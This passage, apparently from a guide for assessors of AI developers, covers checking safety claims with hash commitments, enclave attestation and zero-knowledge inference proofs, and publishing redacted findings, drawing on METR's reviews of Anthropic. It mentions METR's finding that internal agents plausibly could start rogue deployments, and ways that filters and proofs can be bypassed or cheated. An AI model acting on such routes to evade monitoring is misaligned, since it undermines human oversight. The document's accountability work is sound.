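Even if D turns down every request that goes beyond its email, the assessor can still put specific questions to it, test the public filter within the limits of D's terms of service, and ask any evaluator D has named. Customers may know whether D offers exemptions from the filter, and their contracts with D may describe it. Job advertisements can show that D is hiring its first specialist in insider threats, which would be a mild sign that the protection is new. Former employees may know much more, but they may be bound by confidentiality agreements, so the assessor should get legal advice before approaching them.

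None of this will establish who can copy the weights today. Cryptographic methods may eventually let D prove some facts about its systems without letting outsiders inspect them, but for now the assessor has to treat who can copy the weights as unknown and keep a wide range on the estimate.

D's refusal to host an inspection is weak evidence. D might be hiding a problem, or it might have a small security team and requests from ten different assessors. Refusing a smaller request would be more informative, because a developer has less excuse for refusing an hour's work than a three-week visit. The assessor could ask D to show the filter's log on a video call and, if D objects to that, ask for a one-page statement signed by its head of security. The assessor should report exactly which requests D turned down and what reasons it gave.

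Several assessors could also choose a single evaluator together, agree on the questions, and ask D to admit that evaluator once on behalf of them all. This would take less of D's time and expose its secrets to fewer people, so D could no longer plausibly refuse by saying it can't host everyone who asks.

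## Proving a claim without revealing the safeguard

Developer D may turn inspectors away because it doesn't want outsiders to learn how its safeguards work. It could still offer evidence without revealing those details. D could publish a fingerprint of a confidential document, run its filter on hardware that signs a record of the program it ran, or give a mathematical proof that it carried out a calculation correctly. Such evidence is much harder to fake than an email, but it supports narrower claims than the ones D made.

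### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string, which acts as the file's fingerprint. One common function, SHA-3-512, always gives 128 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to find two files that have the same fingerprint.

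D could use a hash function to commit to a document without showing it to anyone:

1. D writes down which products its filter covers, how many people can copy the weights and who approves access.
2. D adds a long random value to the document and keeps both secret.
3. D computes the fingerprint and publishes it. The assessor saves a copy with the date.
4. Later, D gives the document and the random value to the assessor, or publishes them.
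5. The assessor computes the fingerprint again. If it matches, D has not changed the document since step 3.

The random value stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Suppose the document said only "12 employees can copy the weights". Without the random value, anyone with a laptop could compute the fingerprint of that sentence with every number from 1 to 10,000 in less than a second and see which one matched. A 256-bit random value has about 10<sup>77</sup> possibilities, so nobody could try them all. If D commits to each part of the document separately, with a new random value each time, it can later reveal its access policy without revealing the rest.

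Anthropic already uses hash commitments for the software flaws that its models find (Anthropic, 2026). Its public ledger listed 7,349 fingerprints on 2 November. Until Anthropic has told a project's maintainers about a flaw, the ledger shows only a fingerprint and a date. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the original record so that readers can check it against the fingerprint. But the company warns that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. A fingerprint proves only that a document existed by the time someone outside the company saw the fingerprint, so the assessor keeps a copy in step 3.

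The document may also be false. D could commit to two contradictory documents, one saying that 12 people can copy the weights and another saying 60, and later reveal whichever suits it. Anthropic's ledger has a rule that would make this easier to spot. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a fingerprint, and it marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracts the finding or edits the details. An assessor could similarly ask D to number its commitments and account for every one.

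The developer and the assessor should also agree on when the developer must reveal the sealed document, for instance after a theft or after two years. Otherwise the developer could keep an embarrassing document sealed forever. A fixed date also prevents the developer from waiting for an incident and then rewriting its account of who had access.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the program loads, the hardware computes the program's fingerprint and signs a statement containing it with a secret key that the owner can't extract. Anyone can check the signature using a key that the hardware vendor publishes, and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they expected.

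In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used enclaves to run safety tests when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions so that the developer can't cheat. The enclave first sends both sides an encryption key and a signed statement of which program it is running. Each side checks the statement, then sends its material encrypted. The enclave runs the test and signs a second statement, which ties the overall result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. This statement goes into a public log. Customers who later use the model in an enclave can get a signed statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the tested model.

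The design is meant to withstand attackers who intercept or alter messages, and people who control the machine and try to copy its memory or restore an earlier state. It does not protect against attackers who block the service. Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor, which for the prototype was Amazon Web Services. Researchers have found several attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different vendors' hardware so that readers can choose which to believe, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then expose the weights.

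The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which the team compressed to fit in the enclave's memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The costs below are for 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
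| Graphics processor (GPU), no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Using the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as using the same kind of processor without one, and about 48 times as much as using a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. Most of the 48-fold difference comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

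The compressed model was also less accurate, answering 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. An enclave can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but not that the two behave alike. If D had only its compressed model tested, the signed result would provide little evidence about the full model that customers use.

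### A proven filter that misses harmful messages

An enclave can also run a filter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put an open-source filter and the program that calls it into an enclave. The developer then loads its own AI agent, whose instructions stay private. Every message to or from the agent must pass through the program, which returns a signed statement with the reply. This setup made responses and filtering about 34% slower on average. In simulated attacks, checkers detected every change to the filter's code, the signed statement and the reply.

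The filter itself was much less reliable, catching only 54% of the unsafe content in a public set of conversations. Every signature could be valid while nearly half of that content got through, and the paper warns developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety. A dishonest developer can also study an open-source filter to find ways around it. In these experiments, the AI models behind both the filter and the agent ran on other companies' servers, so the signed statement showed that the program had called the filter's model but not what happened on those servers.

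Because D's filter is secret, the public also can't tell whether a fingerprint belongs to a serious filter or to a short list of banned words. D could let one trusted assessor read the filter's code and test it in confidence, and the assessor could then publish the filter's fingerprint. Any customer could then check that the filter that handled a reply was the one the assessor had examined.

D may not have suitable hardware for attestation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and ties the method to particular GPUs. The method doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium chips.

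### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gives a certain result without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The proof needs no special chip. For a language model, the secret numbers are the weights, and the calculation is a very long series of additions and multiplications.

D first commits to the weights and all intermediate results. It then expresses the calculation as polynomials, which are sums of powers such as 3x² + 5x + 1, arranged so that two polynomials are equal if every step is correct and different if any step is wrong. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d can agree at no more than d values of x. Suppose d is a million and the checker picks x at random from 2<sup>64</sup> possible values. The chance that a false calculation passes is then at most 10<sup>6</sup>/2<sup>64</sup>, or about one in 18 trillion, even though the checker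 looked at only one point. D also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the checker learns nothing about the weights from the values D reveals.

D can derive x by hashing its own commitments, so the checker doesn't have to be there to pick it. Because x depends on those commitments, D can't know it until it has fixed the calculation. Anyone can check the finished proof at any time.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full demonstration of zero-knowledge proofs for test results on many types of model. A developer publishes its score together with a proof and a fingerprint of the weights. A customer who later doubts an answer can ask for a proof that it came from weights with the same fingerprint. The models were small, and the language model among them used GPT-2's design.

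Because proofs are slow, South and colleagues suggest sending the answer immediately and proving it afterwards, or proving only the answers that someone challenges. If D secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its replies, 30 random challenges would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those replies.

### The proof systems of November 2026

Zero-knowledge proofs now work on far larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve is meant to show that a reply came from the model the provider named, not from a cheaper substitute or an attacker. Within weeks, two other systems, FlashProve-Next and Sable, took different approaches to the same problem. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the Sable system and compares it with FlashProve.

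| System | Main test model | Computing needed for a proof | Size of a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 72 to 94 times ordinary use, per GPU | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times ordinary use | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds on one GPU | 8 MB | Yes |

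The overheads aren't directly comparable, because each team measured against a different baseline. They are also more manageable than they look. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and someone with 24 processor threads can check a proof in about 17 seconds. Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents, according to Solberg. But Sable's proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

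FlashProve doesn't fully prove that a particular model wrote a particular reply. By default, a proof covers the model's processing of up to 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models usually make between likely words, and it would accept a reply that someone had cut short. Sable checks the whole reply, including those choices and where the reply ends.

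Both systems also prove a whole-number version of the model, because rounding in ordinary AI calculations can vary from one run to the next. The top-ranked next token differed between FlashProve's version and the ordinary model in 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable the figure was 13.7%. A company that served the ordinary version might therefore be unable to prove some of its honest replies.

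FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding, but it lets some cheating through. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering both limits to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

The mathematics of FlashProve has unusually strong support because the team proved its main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. However, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the software people run all match. The release includes a slow proof checker that has itself been verified in Lean, which an assessor could use in an important case.

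For an assessor, the most useful application is probably checking that a product uses the model that was tested. An evaluator who tests D's model in January has no other easy way to know whether customers are using the same model in March.

### Proving that D's filter ran

None of these proofs would automatically cover D's filter. A filter is usually a separate model, and Song excludes external classifiers from the first version of FlashProve-Next. However, a provider could commit to a classifier and prove it separately. D could then prove that a filter with a particular fingerprint had examined a particular request and allowed it.

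Suppose the filter needs 1% as much computing as the main model, and a proof takes 72 times as much computing as running the filter. Proving every decision would then add 72% to the computing needed to run the main model. Proving one decision in 100, chosen at random after the reply, would add less than 1%.

But a proof made later doesn't show when the filter first ran. D could send replies unfiltered and run the filter only on requests that are challenged. To rule this out, D could publish a commitment to the filter's decision with each reply, before it knows which replies the assessor will pick. Attestation solves the problem more directly, because the program in the enclave can hold back each reply until the filter has finished.

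Either kind of proof covers only the replies it accompanies. An assessor with 1,000 valid proofs from D's public app would learn nothing from them about the copies that D's staff use. Missing proofs can still alert people to a failure. If the software on Anthropic's contractor platforms had rejected every reply without proof of filtering, someone would probably have noticed on the first day that the classifiers were off.

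### Claims that technical proof can't reach

D could encrypt the weights so that only an enclave running the approved program can unlock them, which would make it harder for staff to switch the filter off. Someone at D would still decide which programs to approve, so the assessor would need to know who that was and whether one person could do it alone. D also had the weights in usable form when it trained the model. D can prove that one copy is locked, but no fingerprint, chip or proof can rule out an unlocked copy on a different server.

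| Claim D might make | Best technical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| We had a written access policy in January | A fingerprint that the assessor saved in January | Whether staff follow the policy |
| The filter checked this reply | Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof | Whether it checks the others |
| The filter stops dangerous requests | A test on secret questions in an enclave | Requests unlike the ones in the test |
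| Staff can't run the model without the filter | Weights that only an approved program can unlock | Other copies, and who approves programs |
| Only 12 people have copied the weights | An access log with regular published fingerprints | Copying that the log didn't record |
| Our staff would report a theft | None | The whole claim |

The methods can't verify claims about staff because they apply to files and calculations. A log may show that an administrator approved a request at 3 p.m., but not whether the administrator read it, lent a colleague a password or took a bribe. The methods also can't be used to decide whether D should count contractors as insiders. An assessor has to investigate these questions through interviews and inspection.

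D's claim about insiders is largely of this kind, so the newest proof systems would help with it less than the oldest and simplest method, which is to publish a fingerprint of the access policy. D could do this today, at almost no cost and without revealing any of the policy. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the policy works, but a developer that refuses a visit on grounds of secrecy would have trouble using the same excuse for not publishing a fingerprint.

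## Publishing findings that rest on confidential evidence

Suppose Developer D changes its mind about access and lets the assessor read a confidential test report on its filter. In the test, 300 harmful requests produced 200 harmful answers with the filter off and six with it on. D won't let the assessor quote the figures. The assessor has good evidence that the filter works but has to decide what to tell readers, who can't see that evidence.

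### Four choices

| Choice | What the review would print | What readers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the evidence | "We found no published evidence that D's filter works." | That unpublished evidence exists |
| Report only a conclusion | "We believe that D's filter works well." | What the belief is based on |
| Attribute the claim to D | "D says that its filter stops nearly all harmful requests." | That the assessor has read a test report |
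| Publish with redactions | "We read a test report and concluded that the filter stops most requests of the kind tested. D asked us to withhold the figures, and our conclusion depends on them." | The figures |

If the assessor omits the evidence, the printed sentence is still true, because it concerns only what D has published. But if the assessor also publishes a risk estimate, it would have to either ignore evidence it believes or let that evidence affect the estimate without telling anyone. The second would be worse, because readers would wrongly think they could trace the estimate to public documents.

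Reporting only a conclusion is close to what S&P did with companies' confidential budgets. Readers could compare S&P's grades with later defaults, which gave them some reason to trust its judgement. A new AI assessor has no such track record. Attributing the claim to D makes D publicly responsible for it, which is right when the assessor has only D's word. Here the assessor has more than that, so this would understate the evidence, and D would have to agree to the attribution.

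Publishing with redactions usually tells readers the most, as long as the assessor adds a redaction statement saying whether the developer removed anything and whether the assessor's conclusions depend on it. The statement can be short. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato told readers that the cuts were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. None of this material had affected METR's conclusions. Such a list keeps readers from imagining something worse without revealing any secrets.

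### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had to make these choices for four companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI.

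METR then published its findings in four steps:

1. It wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its confidential details METR could publish, and could redact or anonymise the others.
3. METR wrote one public report about all four.
4. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. This was a courtesy, so they could comment but had no right to approve or block the report. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

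METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to get a company's approval for its reports, so the lack of a veto was an improvement. A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator who expects one may write a milder draft. The four companies had a week, half the time the assessor gave D to reply, but they had already dealt with the confidential details and only had to look for mistakes.

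The agreements had a serious weakness, though. A company could leave the exercise at any time before it approved confidential details for publication, and METR would not tell the public. METR acknowledged that any company could have left for any reason. If six companies had started and the two with the worst private reports had left, the public report would have covered only the best four, and readers would have taken it for a fair picture of the industry. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. METR could have avoided the problem by naming every company that started, just as European credit rating agencies must name borrowers that shop around for ratings.

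Covering several companies in one report also makes it easier to publish sensitive facts, because the assessor can attribute a fact to "one company" without naming it. This doesn't work in a review of D alone, because readers would know which company the fact was about.

### How METR's relationships affected its judgement

METR depends on companies for access, and it was unusually open about how this affected the report. It offered companies a silent exit partly to maintain good working relationships. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

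Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is good editing, but an evaluator might do it only when the claim is unflattering. The assessor of D can guard against this by asking whether they would have kept an equally weak compliment. Avoiding comparisons between companies does more harm, because a company with poor monitoring is under less pressure to improve if readers can't identify it.

The relationships also affect how to read the redaction statement. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It also said that they had removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims. METR judged that these did not matter enough to mention individually, and it called such judgements subjective. A clean redaction statement therefore means that the evaluator thinks its conclusions hold without any details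 the companies removed.

METR stood by its conclusions, but it wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### What redaction statements can show

METR published three more documents about Anthropic that autumn, each with a redaction statement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, covers one part of the company's August report. In November, METR published a review of the part on automated research and a longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work.

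| METR document | What a company could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact or anonymise its confidential information | No redactions important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
| Review of the automated research section, November | Redact any non-public information | The review describes every redaction important to its conclusions |
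| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing from it, probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had seen little worth hiding. They worked only from the company's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The November assessment drew on far more confidential data, so Anthropic had far more to remove. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer has interfered, because it also depends on how much confidential information the assessor saw.

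Redaction statements also can't reveal that a veto was used. If Anthropic had blocked the October review, the statement that it had the right to do so would also have gone unpublished. An assessor who accepts a veto should at least get permission to announce the review before it starts, so that people will notice if it never appears.

### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

The November assessment is the hardest test so far of publishing with redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that they also received data on training methods, computing power and forecasts for a future model.

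METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Someone who saw only these numbers could believe that the pace of progress had doubled or that it had increased modestly.

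The confidential evidence might have narrowed that range, but METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items that METR had seen but could not describe were key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which means improvement in training methods rather than the use of more computing power. Readers can learn from the table that METR saw these estimates, but not whether they pointed towards 1.3 or 3.

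Even so, the table lets readers trust some conclusions more than others. Mowshowitz lists among the report's central conclusions that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust, but they can partly examine the estimate of a doubling because METR published the benchmark analysis.

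Mowshowitz also takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes the case stronger. That is possible, but informative evidence can weaken a case as well as strengthen it, and METR warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers shouldn't raise their estimate just because some of the evidence is secret.

Redaction can hide stronger evidence while leaving weaker evidence public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, but readers can see them and can't see the measurements that METR relied on more. This will often happen even when a developer acts in good faith, because precise internal measurements are both the best evidence for an assessor and the most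 useful information for a competitor.

METR said some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. The assessor of D could have the same problem. A sentence such as "D asked us to withhold the name of the one product the filter doesn't cover" would prompt attackers to look for that product. A broader description, such as "details of the filter's coverage", would be safer, but readers would learn less about how serious the omission was.

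### Facts that redaction statements miss

METR also disclosed facts that a standard redaction statement would not include. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the work. METR had no conclusion to redact, yet readers still learned that the question had come up and that nobody outside the company had answered it.

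One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures matter more when most of the evidence is secret, because readers who can't check it can at least look for reasons why the people who did might be biased.

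### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

Redaction can also change how certain a claim sounds. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version. According to Brinsa's comparison of the two, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

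METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5% below two, a much smaller gap than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible as a best guess, because if the estimate was more likely too high than too low, the true figure probably did not exceed two. But if Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that it did, then by its own estimate the public statement had a 60% chance of being true, and most readers would have taken it as close to certain. The missing qualification contained nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, so it is hard to see how leaving it out protected a trade secret.

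The factor of two comes from a two-part threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's contribution plausibly explains the increase. Readers of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was still short of the first part, when the private version showed that the company wasn't sure.

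Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text. Cotra concluded from the public version that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The announcement doesn't make the August statement false, because it relied on a forecast and came three months later, but readers of the private version would have been less surprised by it.

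METR could notice the difference because it had both versions. An assessor who reads only the private version may never realise what the public hasn't been told. If D publishes a page about its filter, the assessor should compare that page with the internal documents and look for different numbers, missing exceptions and dropped words such as "probably".

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

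An assessor with confidential evidence may agree with a developer's conclusion but find the published argument for it poor. METR (2026) took this view of the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Part of the argument rested on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

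Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR published both judgements, since reporting only its agreement would have made the survey look better than it was.

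The assessor of D could do the same with numbers. On the earlier assumptions, D's model carried an expected risk of serious misuse of 0.85% over the next year before D sent any reply. If confidential tests and an inspection went well, the figure fell to 0.42%. A review could print both:

> Using only public evidence, we would estimate the risk at 0.85%. After seeing confidential evidence from D, we estimate it at 0.42%.

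Readers then know that evidence nobody else can check halved the estimated risk. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the assessor misread that evidence so badly that it should be ignored can average the two estimates to get about 0.63%.

However, publishing two exact estimates can reveal the developer's secret. If the secret is a single number, such as the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards, and the assessor has published its formula, anyone can calculate that number from the estimates. Rounding the estimates or giving ranges makes this harder.

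### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In a September essay, written before METR's assessment appeared, Cotra argued that evaluators should share as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions if they could judge the evidence themselves.

Cotra gives three reasons to publish. First, companies need to know what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to copy it, and legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share this privately. Second, publication brings in scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress and could push for safer standards. Third, it lets people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a careless one,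 and a company can hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is necessary to protect intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, had an appendix on methods but omitted the prompts and code METR used. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as Cotra could. Readers of the November assessment are in a much weaker position. Brinsa reports that METR itself wrote that these readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

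Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) soon built on that judgement in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They used METR's figures to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which was one reason they moved their forecast of automated AI research forward to 2027. They noted that this depended on METR being right. Two to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7, and the same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives about 1.2 and 2.4. Those speeds would imply quite different forecasts, and outsiders can't use the redacted evidence to choose between them.

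### Anthropic's reasons for confidentiality

Anthropic described the redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish defended them by saying that rivals could use the details to speed up their own research and that the information had commercial value.

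The argument for redaction is partly about safety. If AI is already progressing too quickly for anyone to manage the risks, publicly explaining how to speed it up could do harm. Anthropic would rather give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. But redactions also protect the company's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for competitive advantage.

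The dispute reached the British Parliament on 27 November, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

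Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, to receive the report in confidence by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing material, but did not prevent a company from showing it privately to a parliamentary committee. The company's reasoning also strengthened the concern that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

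Byrne's second request is harder to refuse. A committee that kept the report secret would not speed up other developers, so Anthropic could object only that the report might leak. Disclosure to the committee would still not achieve everything Cotra wants, because outside scientists couldn't examine the evidence. It would mainly add a second group of readers who don't depend on Anthropic for access, and they would probably need technical advisers to interpret the report.

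Anthropic's stated agreement with METR provides only limited reassurance. The company has seen all the evidence, but it isn't independent, and a finding that worries safety researchers may appeal to investors. Agreement from someone who had read the same material and had no stake in the company would be more persuasive.

Cotra's argument and Anthropic's conflict most sharply when the evidence of risk also shows how to build better models. Estimates of algorithmic progress do this, but most evidence about D's safeguards doesn't. A rival can't train a better model by learning that 12 people have access to D's weights, or that D tests its filter every month. Those facts might interest a thief, but the number of people reveals much less than their names. D would have a good case for hiding the requests that still get past its filter, but a much weaker one for hiding their number.

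### Charnock and colleagues' recommendations

Charnock and colleagues consider four levels of disclosure for evaluators who work inside a company: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Each should cover the scope of the work, the findings and the evidence for them, the main limitations and uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed.

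The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so that the developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and would tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The developer would then publish its own report on which recommendations it intended to adopt and how, followed by regular progress updates.

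METR's November assessment met part of this standard, because METR kept control of its conclusions and told readers that the redactions were material. But Anthropic's right to redact was broad, since it covered any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns.

A narrower agreement with D could list what D may remove: details that would help someone get past a safeguard, personal information about staff, and technical information that would help a rival build a model. D would have to say which of these reasons applied to each cut. If the assessor disagreed, it could print that D had removed a passage for a reason the assessor did not accept. The agreement should also list facts that D can't remove, such as whether a safeguard was present when the assessor looked.

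A quarterly report may be too much work for a small assessor, but the same terms would suit a single review.

### Wording for Developer D

Assessors often write "we were told" or "we understand that" when they have only a developer's word. Both phrases hide the speaker. "D told us" is better because readers can see that the claim came from the company under review. For an unverified claim, the assessor could print:

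> D told us by email in January that it protects its model's weights against theft by insiders, but it gave us no evidence, and we have not checked the claim.

The assessor can use "we saw" for something that its own staff observed. The sentence should specify whether they saw a policy, a log or the filter running, and who chose what they looked at. If D prepared a demonstration for one product, "D showed us" would be more accurate. Suppose D later permits an inspection with marked requests, on condition that the assessor doesn't describe how the filter works. The finding could read:

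> On 12 February we watched D send a marked request through each of its five products and saw all five requests reach the filter. D asked us to withhold how the filter works, but this finding does not depend on that information.

A statement about which requests developer D's filter covers doesn't show that the filter stops harmful ones, so the assessor shouldn't shorten it to "we verified D's filter". To make a claim about how well the filter works, the assessor should write "we tested" and describe the test and its results, as in "We tested D's filter in February by sending 300 harmful requests through D's public app, and six produced harmful answers." If D ran the test and the assessor only read the results, the assessor should write "D reported" or "we read D's test results".

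METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had influenced its updated review of the February report. The assessor of D should mark each sentence that such evidence influenced, because readers can't tell which findings are affected from a general note at the front that "some findings draw on confidential information".

A refusal needs equally careful wording, because "D would not disclose" sounds guilty and "we were unable to determine" makes it sound as if D had nothing to do with it. The review should give the question and D's reason:

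> We asked D how many people can copy its model's weights, and D declined to tell us, saying that the number was confidential.

"Declined" would be wrong if D had missed the deadline or replied that it didn't know. The assessor should report a reply of "we don't know" as a finding in its own right.

Before an inspection, the developer and the assessor should agree on the wording of any published findings that will rest on confidential evidence, including the unfavourable versions. For example, if the inspection checks whether five marked requests reach a safety filter, they could agree that the review will state how many did, whatever the number is. Otherwise the developer could wait for the result and then decide whether it was confidential.

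## When the dispute stays open or the claim proves false

Publishing the review doesn't settle whether Developer D's safeguards exist. D may send evidence a month later, replace the model, or admit that its filter never ran on one of its products. It may also send nothing, leaving its two claims unverified for years.

### A log of open claims

The assessor can keep a public log of the claims it could not settle. The entry for D's filter might read:

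> D claimed in a January email that it filters requests about biological weapons. The claim concerns D's newest model as of 4 January. There is no evidence for the claim. A test log, or an inspection that covers all five products, would settle it. The next review is on 3 August, or sooner if D releases a new model, describes the filter publicly or reports an incident.

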